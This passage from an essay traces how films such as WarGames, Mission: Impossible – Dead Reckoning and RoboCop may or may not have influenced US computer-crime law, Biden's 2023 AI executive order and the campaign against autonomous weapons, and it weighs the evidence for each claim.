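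At a congressional hearing in September 1983, the chairman, Dan Glickman, also showed about four minutes of the film to explain the problem. A House committee report on the computer crime law of 1984 called the film's portrayal of dialling into computers realistic. Congress later expanded that law into the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Calo says doesn't cover recklessness by AI companies. But real break-ins may also explain why Congress acted. The news that summer was full of a group of Milwaukee teenagers who had broken into computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory, and one of them testified at Glickman's hearing.

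Both the directive and the law dealt with people breaking into computers, which was already possible with a telephone and a home computer. The film's other danger, a machine that controls nuclear weapons and misunderstands what it is doing, had no obvious influence on either.

Forty years later, Joe Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David with Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff. Its villain is a rogue AI called the Entity, which sinks a submarine in the opening minutes. On 30 October 2023 Biden signed an executive order on AI that, among other things, required developers of the most powerful systems to share safety test results with the government. Fortune (2023) quotes Reed as saying that if Biden hadn't already been concerned, "he saw plenty more to worry about".

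Reed was joking, hedged the remark with an "if", and didn't credit the film with the order. Other writers strengthened the claim as they repeated it. Two days later, another article in Fortune (2023) stated that the Entity had "helped inspire" Biden to sign. The A.V. Club's article was headlined *Joe Biden apparently started taking AI seriously after watching Mission: Impossible—Dead Reckoning*.

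The dates count against that version. *Dead Reckoning* opened in July 2023, but *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, an unsigned copy of a magazine profile and so a weak source, says Reed was already in charge of developing the administration's AI strategy that spring, when he invited three critics of the technology industry to the White House. Fortune (2023) also reports months of meetings before anyone drafted the order, including two where Biden's science advisers focused on AI and two where his cabinet discussed it. The film may have made Biden more worried, but no known provision of the order depends on it.

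### The campaigners against killer robots

Presidents watch films in private, so accounts of their reactions usually depend on an aide's memory. Charli Carpenter, by contrast, could study a policy campaign while it was going on. Scholars had often claimed that popular culture was connected to global policy, but they had rarely checked this by observation. To check it, Carpenter interviewed leading campaigners against autonomous weapons and watched them at important events.

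Carpenter was interested in "constitutive" theories, according to which stories help form the ideas people use to understand an issue. If such a theory is right, a film could matter even if it persuaded nobody to join the campaign. For example, a lawyer, a roboticist and a diplomat who share little technical vocabulary could all talk about *RoboCop*. Campaigners did use films in public. In February 2014, when a remake of *RoboCop* came out, Mary Wareham, who coordinated the campaign, published a piece titled "Robocop Hits the Right Messages".

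The campaign had been running since 2013, and several of its leaders, including Wareham, had worked for years on banning landmines and cluster bombs. That earlier work explains their objection to a new kind of weapon at least as well as *RoboCop* does, although Wareham's headline, read alone, might suggest that the film inspired the campaign.

Campaigners whose opponents accuse them of scaremongering have a reason to play down science fiction in an interview. Carpenter's time at campaign events helps address this problem, because she could compare what people told her with how they talked to each other. Her survey experiment with Young found little effect of film reminders on the general public, but it didn't study campaigners. Neither method could easily detect a slower influence, for example if a diplomat already understood what an autonomous weapon was from growing up with robot films.
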